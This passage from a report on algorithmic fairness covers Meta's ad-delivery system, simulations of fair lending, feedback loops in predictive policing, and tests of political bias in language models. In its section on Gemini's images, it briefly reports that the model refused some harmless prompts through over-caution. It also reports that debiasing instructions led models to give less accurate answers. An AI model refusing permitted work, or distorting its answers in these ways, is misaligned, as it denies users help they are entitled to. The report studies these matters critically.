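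The researchers also raise the possibility of letting people turn off personalised ranking for housing, job and credit advertisements. Meta would not need to estimate anyone's race to do this, but competition from other advertisers could still skew the audience.

### The end of court oversight

The Justice Department announced that the court would oversee Meta's compliance with the settlement until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system since then. As of July 2026, Austin's statement on the system had not been updated since December 2023. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a list of changes to its advertising interface up to early November, includes none to the rules for housing advertisements, but Meta could switch the system off without changing the interface.

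An outside test could help settle the question. Imana and colleagues ran one that relied on the market areas in Meta's reports to advertisers to infer race. On 22 June 2026, five days before oversight was due to end, Meta replaced those areas with a different set, so anyone repeating the test would have to build new audiences around the new areas.

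## Lending and policing: when decisions change the people and the data

Meta's targets concerned who saw a housing advertisement, not what happened to those people afterwards. Most formal definitions also leave out later effects, because an auditor applies them by comparing groups within one batch of decisions. But a loan can improve or ruin the borrower's finances, and a police patrol produces records that help determine where the next patrol goes. Such decisions create a feedback loop, in which they change the people or data that later decisions depend on. A system that passes a fairness check can therefore still leave a group worse off over time.

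### When a loan helps the borrower and when it pays the bank

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that uses credit scores to decide who gets a loan. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and a borrower who defaults loses 150. In one version, the bank makes a profit of one unit on each repaid loan and loses four units on each default. If p is the probability of repayment, the average results of a loan are

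borrower's change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

bank's profit = p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4.

The loan helps the borrower on average if the probability of repayment, p, is above two-thirds, but it is profitable for the bank only if p is above 80%. If the bank loses ten units on a default, that threshold rises to about 91%. Someone with a 75% chance of repaying would gain about 19 points on average from the loan, but the bank would refuse it in both cases.

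A default can cost the bank the whole sum, while repayment earns it only the interest, so the bank is more cautious than the borrower needs to be. Liu and colleagues proved that when this is true, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. A lender that loses little from defaults, perhaps because it can seize the borrower's car, might not be this cautious. If a default cost it no more than a repaid loan earned, it would lend to anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, including many people whose scores would fall on average.

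### How far equal selection rates extend lending

Take an invented group of 100 people, and suppose the bank lends to the most reliable 25 first, then to the next 25, and so on:

| Next 25 people's chance of repaying | Average change in their scores | Share of the group with loans | Average change across the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | 25% | +13.1 |
| 70% | +7.5 | 50% | +15.0 |
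| 40% | −60.0 | 75% | 0 |
| 20% | −105.0 | 100% | −26.3 |

A bank that breaks even at 80% would lend to only the first 25. Now suppose it would lend to 90% of a richer group, and a regulator requires equal selection rates. The bank will choose a common rate between 25% and 90%. At 50%, the poorer group does slightly better than without the rule. At 75%, its average score does not change, because the last 25 borrowers lose as much as the first 50 gain. At 90%, its average score falls by almost 16 points.

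The common rate depends partly on the sizes of the groups. Raising it adds profitable loans in the richer group and unprofitable ones in the poorer group. If the poorer group is small, the bank loses little on those loans, so it sets the rate close to 90%. The rule is therefore most likely to harm a small minority, which is presumably the kind of group the regulator wanted to protect.

Liu and colleagues also examined equal true positive rates (equivalently, equal false negative rates), under which people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. They described settings in which this rule helps a group that equal selection rates would harm, and others in which the reverse is true.

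Requiring equal true positive rates can even reduce lending to the poorer group. Suppose Group A, the poorer group, has 30 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 70 with a 10% chance, while Group B has 50 people at 90% and 50 at 70%. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 30 people in Group A and 50 in Group B. Its loans go to 27 of the 34 people in Group A who would repay (79%), but only 45 of the 80 in Group B (56%). The cheapest way for the bank to equalise these rates is levelling down, which here means turning away about nine of the 30 good borrowers in Group A, the group that already received fewer loans.

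### The simulation with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues simulated the effects of these rules using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The data included whether people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. The simulated population was 18% Black and 82% white.

When the bank lost four units on a default, requiring equal selection rates lowered the Black group's average score. Requiring equal true positive rates and maximising profit had similar effects, and neither lowered the score. When the bank lost ten units, it lent more cautiously, and none of the rules lowered the score. Whether requiring equal selection rates harmed the same group of people therefore depended on how much the bank lost on a default, which an auditor comparing selection rates would have no reason to examine.

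The credit scores were real, but the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting were assumptions. If a default lowered a score by only 75 points, a loan would help anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, and much more lending would count as beneficial. The model covers only one round of loans, leaves a person's score unchanged after a refusal, and measures welfare by credit score alone. Someone who borrowed to repair a car and kept a job as a result may be better off despite a later default.

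A fairness rule is more likely to help a group when the bank underestimates how reliably its members repay, because the bank then lends them too little. Applicants whom the bank expects to repay 70% of the time, but who would repay 85% of the time, would gain 41 points each on average.

The study convincingly shows that a fairness rule can harm the group it is meant to protect, but it can't establish how often this happens. Finding that out would require following real applicants near the threshold and comparing those who got loans with those who did not.

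With good evidence of this kind, a bank could also aim at the outcome directly. Liu and colleagues suggested maximising the disadvantaged group's average gain, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the table, that would mean lending to half the group, if the profit limit allowed it. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method that lets the user limit the probability that the trained model violates a requirement about long-term impact.

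### Many rounds of lending

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the lending model to many rounds, letting borrowers return with new scores. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the results. A bank that equalised true positive rates sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising bank would. Over the simulation, it gave that group significantly more loans, but the gap in credit scores between the groups widened. Srinivasan points out that whether the group is better off depends on whether one judges by loans or credit scores. Credit scores seem the better measure here, since a loan that ends in default may not help the borrower, though neither measure shows what people did with the money.

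The simulation also found that equal true positive rates in every round do not guarantee equal rates overall. An invented example with two years shows why. It counts only applicants who would repay:

| | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 270 of 300 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both years | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

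An auditor who checks each year separately will find no gap. Over the two years, however, the bank refused 40% of the reliable applicants in Group 2 and 20% of those in Group 1, because a larger share of Group 2 applied when the bank was strict. The bank can say in its defence that it treated people who applied in the same year alike. But if its earlier decisions affected when people were ready to apply, the two-year figure also deserves attention.

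Refused applicants may also stop applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated people who give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happened to their peers. When these applicants leave, a bank can look fairer. Suppose 100 reliable people apply and the bank refuses 40 of them, a false negative rate of 40%. If 20 of those 40 do not apply again and the bank makes the same decisions about everyone else, the rate falls to 20 out of 80, or 25%, even though the bank approves the same 60 people as before.

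The bank has trouble calculating even this rate because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) tests a method for pursuing long-term fairness despite this gap in the data. The tests start from real data, including credit scores and COMPAS records, but rely on simple assumed rules for how each decision changes people.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

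Police have a similar problem, since they mostly learn about drug crime where they look for it. Predictive policing software estimates where crime will occur to help police decide where to patrol. PredPol, one of the best-known products, adapted a model of earthquakes. Each recorded crime temporarily raised the predicted rate in the same area, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. PredPol used only the type, place and time of past crimes, so it would have passed a test of fairness through unawareness.

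In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They combined a national survey of drug use, which doesn't depend on the police, with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics, and estimated that drug use was fairly evenly spread across the city. But police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations as in areas outside them.

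Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. This disparity came from the historical records, without any feedback. To study feedback, the researchers ran a second simulation in which police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and those extra crimes went into the next day's data. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen.

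In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered several objections to the Oakland study. One was that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest, and that reports have biases of their own. Another was that the study counted drug users where they live, although they may use drugs elsewhere. Lum cited research suggesting that most drug use happens indoors, and noted that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. This reply only partly answers the objection, because the police may find most possession on the street.

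The most serious objection was that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum did not dispute this, but said the argument applied to any model that learns from unadjusted police records. That is true of the bias in the records, but the feedback is probably weaker for a crime like burglary, which victims often report whether or not a patrol is nearby.

### Two districts with equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) isolates the feedback in a much simpler model. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for the North district and black for the South. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

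Suppose a patrol always finds one crime, whichever district it visits, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Records (North, South) | Chance of patrolling North | District patrolled | New records (North, South) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | North | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 67% | North | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 75% | South | 3, 2 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 60% | North | 4, 2 |
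| 5 | 4, 2 | 67% | North | 5, 2 |

North now has a 71% chance of getting the next patrol, although both districts have the same amount of crime. The districts' shares of patrols eventually settle, but at levels that depend on early luck. Every final split is equally likely from this starting point, so there is a 50% chance that one district will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

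If the urn starts with many records, the split of patrols depends less on luck and more on those initial records. With 600 records for North and 400 for South, North would keep getting about 60% of the patrols indefinitely, because its extra patrols would find just enough extra crime to maintain its share of the records. In this case the feedback preserves the original bias without making it much worse.

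The outcome is worse if the districts differ slightly. Ensign and colleagues proved that if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district will eventually get all the patrols. This may take a very long time, however. In this model, the number of records in the second district grows roughly as the number in the first to the power of 1.1. If both districts start with the same number of records and the police never discard any, the second reaches 90% of the total only when the first has about 3.5 billion times as many records as it started with.

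A larger difference in crime and a shorter memory speed this up. Ensign and colleagues ran the model with Lum and Isaac's estimates for two Oakland areas, 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. In 1,000-day simulations, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the first area, although that area had only 56.7% of the crime.

### Discarding some of the records

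The proposed correction discards more records from the district that gets more patrols. Suppose the police send 80 of 100 patrols to North and 20 to South, and half of the patrols in each district find a crime. The police record 40 crimes in North and 10 in South. They keep each North record with 20% probability, which is South's share of the patrols, and each South record with 80% probability, which is North's share. On average, this leaves eight records from each district, correctly showing that crime is equal in the two.

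The general argument is almost as short. Let s be North's share of the patrols, and let a and b be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in North and South. The probability of adding a record on a given day is

North: s × a × (1 − s)

South: (1 − s) × b × s.

Both expressions contain s(1 − s), so new records accumulate in the ratio a to b regardless of how the police divide their patrols. With this correction, the Oakland simulation settled close to the right share of 56.7%. PredPol's own predictions also moved near the right level, although they remained noisy. Police could apply the correction without access to the software's internal workings, because it changes only the input data.

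Crimes that residents report do not need this correction, because police learn of them even in districts without patrols. These reports also weaken the feedback considerably. If reports and police discoveries count equally, and residents report crime accurately, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of the patrols, which is more than the correct 56.7% but far less than 100%.

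### What the policing model assumes

The correction recovers the ratio of crimes that patrols find, which may differ from the ratio of crimes that people commit. If officers stop and search people more aggressively in North and so record twice as many crimes per visit there, the corrected system will send North two-thirds of the patrols even though crime is equal. Residents' reports can also mislead, because people who distrust the police may not call them. Ensign and colleagues acknowledged that their solution might fail if recorded crime does not track actual crime, a problem that Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland.

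The model also assumes that patrols do not affect crime. If they deter it, officers will find less crime in a heavily patrolled district over time, and the loop may slow down or reverse. Randomised trials in Los Angeles suggested that patrols guided by the software prevented crime. The police made more arrests at the predicted locations, but no more than the higher crime rates there would explain. This is some evidence against a severe runaway effect in practice, at least for the crimes in the trials.

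*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This finding does not settle whether the software distributed patrols fairly. The pattern could come from feedback, biased initial records, real differences in crime, or all of them, and each would call for a different response.

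The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing their budget, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing two months later. The company behind PredPol later renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and distinguished five loops according to what a decision changes:

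| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Reliable people stop applying after the bank refuses them |
| Individual | The people or places themselves | Patrols deter crime in a district |
| Feature | The information recorded about a person | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | The data used to retrain or test the model | Police record drug crime mainly where they patrol |
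| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |

Several feedback loops can operate at once. A bank that refuses someone may discourage that person from applying again and lose the chance to learn whether they would have repaid. Discarding records in proportion to patrols addresses the model loop in policing, but a bank could not bring back discouraged applicants by adjusting its data.

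In some loops, which Pagan and colleagues call adversarial, people respond strategically. A borrower might open several credit accounts to raise a score without becoming more able to repay, which makes the bank's information less accurate. Offenders might move to a district with fewer patrols, which changes where crime happens.

It can be hard to tell whether a decision has changed a person or only that person's record, and the interpretation of Liu and colleagues' results depends on which it is. If a default leaves a family poorer, a fall in its credit score reflects real harm. If the family was already unlikely to repay and the default only revealed this, the lower score is more accurate than the old one, though it may still make the next loan harder to get.

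Feedback can also reduce bias. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a recommendation system initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and new information about the users gradually removed the error. Similarly, if a bank lends to a reliable borrower whose credit score is misleadingly low, the repayments could make the score more accurate, but the bank has to make that first loan.

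## Language models and image generators: one system, many contexts

A bank uses a credit model to make one decision about each applicant, so an auditor can at least list the people refused. A language model, which writes text in reply to a request (a prompt), might summarise a CV, explain a tax rule and draft a campaign speech within the same minute. Image generators are used for just as wide a range of pictures. Most prompts select nobody, so there is no selection rate to calculate. Few have a recorded outcome. For example, no later event will show whether a requested picture of a nurse should have shown a man. An auditor therefore usually cannot count false positives either.

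Developers therefore set rules about the output's content, such as showing a variety of people or treating both political sides alike. They must set them before they know how the system will be used, and a rule that works well for one prompt can be absurd for the next.

### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024 Google let users of its Gemini app create pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported complaints about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about Gemini's apparent refusal to depict white people. Google switched the feature off about three weeks after launch.

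Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). People all over the world use Gemini, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning did not account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

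Suppose a tester asks an image generator for 100 pictures of "a doctor" and 100 of "a German soldier in 1943", and requires that no ethnic group make up more than 60% of either set. Meeting this requirement is arguably a good result for the doctors, but it makes the pictures of soldiers historically inaccurate. Even for the doctors, someone has to decide whether the pictures should match today's medical profession or a more equal one.

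Raghavan did not say whether Google had tried historical prompts before the launch. According to Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the bias "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised better testing and launch procedures.

### Questions where a difference between groups matters

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that Gemini's mistake reflects a wider problem in how researchers test language models. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that 32 were based on the idea that a fair model treats every group the same. This is close to fairness through unawareness. But sometimes the correct answer depends on the group. For example, an American clothing shop that bans headwear can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but may have to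 allow a hijab.

Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the groups differ in a way that matters, and in the other half they don't. Four benchmarks are descriptive, meaning that the answers depend on facts such as employment statistics, the religious make-up of countries or American law. The other four are normative and depend on a stated value, for example that a costume should not exploit another group's culture. These are simplified versions of four questions, with the expected answers in brackets:

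| | The difference matters | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Which group was overrepresented among social service assistants in 2020, white or Black workers? (Black workers) | The same question about white and Asian workers (neither) |
| Normative | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet in a costume contest, a Lakota or a white American? (the white American) | The same question about a tiara (neither) |

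They calculated two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first kind of question that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness shows whether the model draws distinctions only where it should:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where there should be none).

Suppose a model correctly picks a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where the difference matters, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75. Random guessing would give about 0.33 on both.

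The researchers tested ten models from late 2024, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, a small Google model, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Developers often try to reduce bias by adding an instruction to the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried four such instructions on three of the larger models. One asked for an answer that did not rely on stereotypes, and another said that considering any protected characteristic was illegal. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and it fell further on the normative benchmarks. Some models had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after the instruction they said neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged models to recognise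 differences raised difference awareness on the normative benchmarks, but the models also drew more distinctions where there should have been none.

This is good evidence that a general instruction to be unbiased can make answers less accurate. The individual scores are less useful now, because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The normative scores depend on accepting the researchers' values. For example, one benchmark question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white management analysts, and "no additional effort" counts as a wrong answer. A low score on that benchmark could reflect a different view of affirmative action. Wang and colleagues accept that people may dispute these values, and advise users to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

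### How Anthropic and OpenAI test political neutrality

A model that recommends recruiting more Black analysts has also taken a political position, which its developer may not want. In late 2025, two developers published tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) examines one answer at a time, while Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to two opposing requests, such as one for an essay supporting Democratic health-care policy and another for an essay supporting the Republican alternative.

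| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics | About 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five political slants |
| What counts as bias | Giving one side less depth, engagement or evidence | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side only, or refusing without good reason |
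| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |

Anthropic also measured how often models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing views, but scored these separately.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose one user asks why greedy landlords get away with robbing tenants, another asks why the government may rob landlords through rent control, and a model gives both users equally detailed, well-supported answers, each angrier than the question. The pair would probably pass Anthropic's main test because both sides get the same treatment, but both answers would lose marks in OpenAI's test because they amplify each user's slant.

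The reverse can also happen. If the model writes three careful paragraphs when asked to argue for rent control but only a few bullet points when asked to argue against it, the pair of answers fails Anthropic's test. Each answer might still pass OpenAI's test by itself, because OpenAI does not penalise one-sided coverage when the user asks for it.

Anthropic gave its own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handedness scores of 95% and 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97%, xAI's Grok 4 got 96%, GPT-5 got 89% and Meta's Llama 4 got 66%. But Anthropic ran Claude with its standing instructions, which include being even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic disclosed this and said such instructions can noticeably affect the results. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the products people use.

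Grading is another difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded, whereas human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. The two models are consistent with each other, but they could share blind spots, which is a familiar problem of construct validity. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that some disagreements arose because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

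OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than its earlier models. They did well on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, where liberal questions had the larger effect. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, objected that it had received biased answers to neutral questions. One asked for a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for a government shutdown. The wording is calm, but the one-word limit pushes the model to take a side or refuse, and OpenAI could count either as bias.

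### What the US government requires

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives agencies instructions for carrying it out. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes prioritising historical accuracy. It must also be "ideologically neutral", so developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

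This is not a formal definition, because nobody can check it by calculation. It also depends partly on the developer's intentions. A model that learned a political lean from its training data might score badly on OpenAI's or Anthropic's test even though nobody intended the lean.

Agencies must ask vendors for at least a usage policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests. The memo mentions paired prompts as an example of such a test but does not set a passing score. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The Department of Energy (2026) repeated in its purchasing guidance that agencies must enforce both principles.

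The flexibility makes some sense, since a tool that summarises cyberattacks has little need for a test on abortion. But it also lets two agencies reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and lets a vendor present whichever test makes its model look best.

### Asking people on both sides

Both companies used models as graders. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to grade answers instead. Participants gave their own position on issues such as abortion and gun control, then rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The questions came from real Reddit posts.

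The researchers define a neutral answer in two steps. They first discard any answer that another answer beats, meaning that one side approves of the other answer more and the other side approves of it at least as much. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap

|s₁ − s₂|,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval, from 0 to 1. These are the averages over 20 issues:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
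|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

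Grok's ordinary answers and the two-paragraph answers both have a gap of only 0.01, but both sides preferred the two-paragraph answers. A test of equality alone would miss this important difference. The first step of the definition guards against this kind of levelling down. The two-paragraph answers met the definition on 60% of the issues, more than any of the other seven kinds of answer.

People approved of answers that included both sides only a little less than answers that took their own side, with an average drop of less than 10%. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

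That objection would be stronger for a factual question, where both sides might approve of a false answer. Stray and colleagues therefore chose issues that depend on values. They also criticise the companies' tests as opaque, limited to the American left and right, and untested on human readers. Calling Anthropic's test opaque seems too harsh, because the company published its prompts and grader instructions.

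### Other results from 2026

The Washington Post also tested several chatbots and reported the results in June in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The Decoder summarises some of the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left more often than right, as did Arya, a model that the social media platform Gab promotes as conservative. According to Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides.

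These figures may be compatible with the very different 94% and 95% that Anthropic reported for earlier Claude models. A model can write equally good essays for either side on request and still lean left when someone asks it a question.

Whether an answer is politically neutral also depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Mistral were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. A position near the centre in Sweden may well be left of centre in the United States, so a developer can't make one answer neutral everywhere.

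Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested 11 models in 16 languages:

- from American companies, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4 Fast
- from companies elsewhere, Command A, Aya Expanse 32B, Kimi K2, Qwen-Plus, Mistral Small, Mistral Large and Solar Pro 3.

For each model, language and topic, the researchers collected passages for and against, along with neutral ones, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two groups. Differences associated with language were about five times as large as those associated with the choice of model. Both were small compared with the effect of wording, as differences among prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model made up 88% of the variation. The researchers used only one set of translations, so some of the language effect may come from the translators'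 choice of words.

They also graded pairs of opposing passages with a method adapted from Anthropic's. About 14.5% of the pairs were uneven, and every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. In uneven pairs, the models usually gave better treatment to the side arguing in favour, such as the side supporting environmental policies. However, the share of even-handed pairs ranged from about 86% to 97% depending on which model did the grading. This range is wider than the gap between the top four models in Anthropic's own test, so small differences in such scores mean little.

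### Do the scores predict what happens in use?

OpenAI applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. This overall rate is reassuring, but it is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political answers.

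Researchers usually test models by sending questions through code, which leaves out what a chatbot remembers about its user. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test in the ChatGPT accounts of 160 Americans just before the midterm elections. In each account, ChatGPT answered the same questions twice with its memory on and twice with it off. Two other models rated the slant of the answers on a seven-point scale, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

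With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The project calls these results preliminary, and the average effect of memory is small. A test that averages over users could miss this effect completely. If memory moves Democrats' answers to the left and Republicans' answers equally far to the right, the average slant stays the same even though the two groups get different information.

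It is harder to say whether benchmark scores predict unequal treatment in a task such as screening job applications. Wang and colleagues warn that their own scores may not predict how models behave in specific uses, partly because models can behave differently when they write freely than when they choose from a list. Across the ten models, scores on the older fairness benchmarks had low or negative correlations with scores on the new ones. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but a high score on an older benchmark is clearly weak evidence of fairness in general. Developers still report such scores. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has a section on BBQ, one of the two older benchmarks on which GPT-4o had already scored almost perfectly.

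The other one, DiscrimEval, has a model decide whether a person should get a job or a loan, and changes only the person's age, sex or race. Suppose an employer's model passes this test because changing the name on a CV never changes its decision, but it rejects anyone with a career break. If 100 men and 100 women apply, all able to do the job, and 10 men and 30 women have had a break, the model selects 90% of the men and 70% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.78, which is below four-fifths.

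An employer can also change how the model behaves. Anthropic does not require businesses that build products on Claude to follow its standards of even-handedness, and an employer's instructions about what makes a good candidate could matter more than anything the developer tested. None of the studies above examined real hiring decisions, so an employer cannot use them to determine how a model will treat its applicants.

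But when an employer uses a language model to screen applicants, it again has a single decision and a list of people selected, so it can calculate each group's selection rate as with any other screening tool. It would have to repeat the calculation with new applicants, for the reason the pymetrics study showed.

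## Ways of choosing a definition, tested against the cases

An employer that screens applicants with a language model can count the people it selects, but it still has to decide which rates should be equal. The organisations in the eight cases made that decision in quite different ways.

| Case | Definition | Who chose it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores in court | Calibration | The vendor | Unequal false positive rates, undetected crime |
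| Care management | None stated, but close to calibrated for cost | The vendor, by predicting cost | Need for care |
| Kidney and lung tests | Unawareness | Medical bodies | Equal accuracy, what doctors do with the result |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | Equal false positive shares | City officials | Parents, whether to use a model at all |
| New York hiring tools | Impact ratio without a pass mark | City lawmakers | Errors, age, disability |
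| Meta's housing advertisements | A small gap between eligible and actual audience | Meta and the Justice Department | How many people see the advertisement |
| Lending and policing | Equal selection or true positive rates, unawareness | Researchers, a vendor | Later effects on people and data |
| Language models | Equal treatment of groups or political sides | Developers | Questions where a difference matters |

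The people affected by the errors did not choose the definition in any of these cases. Amsterdam's officials compared several measures and gave reasons for the one they chose, but elsewhere the definition mostly came with a product, a lawsuit or a statute.

### Following a decision tree

Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018, *Aequitas*) had data scientists and policymakers try their audit software before releasing it. Both groups complained that there were too many measures and no guidance on which one suited their problem. The researchers then worked with policymakers to draw up the "fairness tree", a flowchart that leads from questions about a system's use to a measure. Amsterdam later put the tree in its handbook. Its main advantage is that the questions are in ordinary language, so a councillor who has never heard of a false discovery rate can still say whether an investigation helps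 people or hurts them.

If Amsterdam's officials trust the investigators' labels and regard an investigation as a kind of punishment, the tree's last question is who should face equal risk. The answer "every applicant" leads to the false positive share, and "honest applicants" leads to the false positive rate. The city's original model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on both measures. The answer "people the model flags" leads to the false discovery rate, on which the model was worse for Dutch applicants.

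The tree has narrowed a long list to three measures, but the answer to its last question still determines which group has a complaint. Cheng, in *What is the Fairness Tree?*, advises people who cannot answer a question to follow both branches and then rank the definitions they reach. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part of the choice to the user. The tree also assumes that policymakers have already settled the basic policy, and it does not include the Participation Council's answer that the city should not use the model at all.

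The tree can also mislead when a programme has few places. In one of Saleiro and colleagues' own examples, a city wanted to offer preventive help to 150 of about 400,000 people who had repeatedly been in contact with the criminal justice system. Because the programme helps people, the researchers looked at those it missed, using the false omission rate, which here is the share of people left out who go on to reoffend. It was 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people, which they counted as a bias of 1.6 to 1.

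With only 150 places, however, these figures are almost the same as the groups' base rates. The published percentages imply that about 90,000 of the people were Black. Even if the city had given all 150 places to Black people who would otherwise reoffend, the rate would have fallen only from 5.6% to about 5.5%, so no choice of 150 people could have removed the "bias".

Rodolfa and colleagues, two of whom worked on the tree with Saleiro, recognise this problem in their textbook chapter. For small programmes, they recommend comparing recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches. If the tool's choices were equally accurate for both groups, recall in this example would be about 0.7% for Black people and 0.6% for white people, leaving a small gap in favour of Black people.

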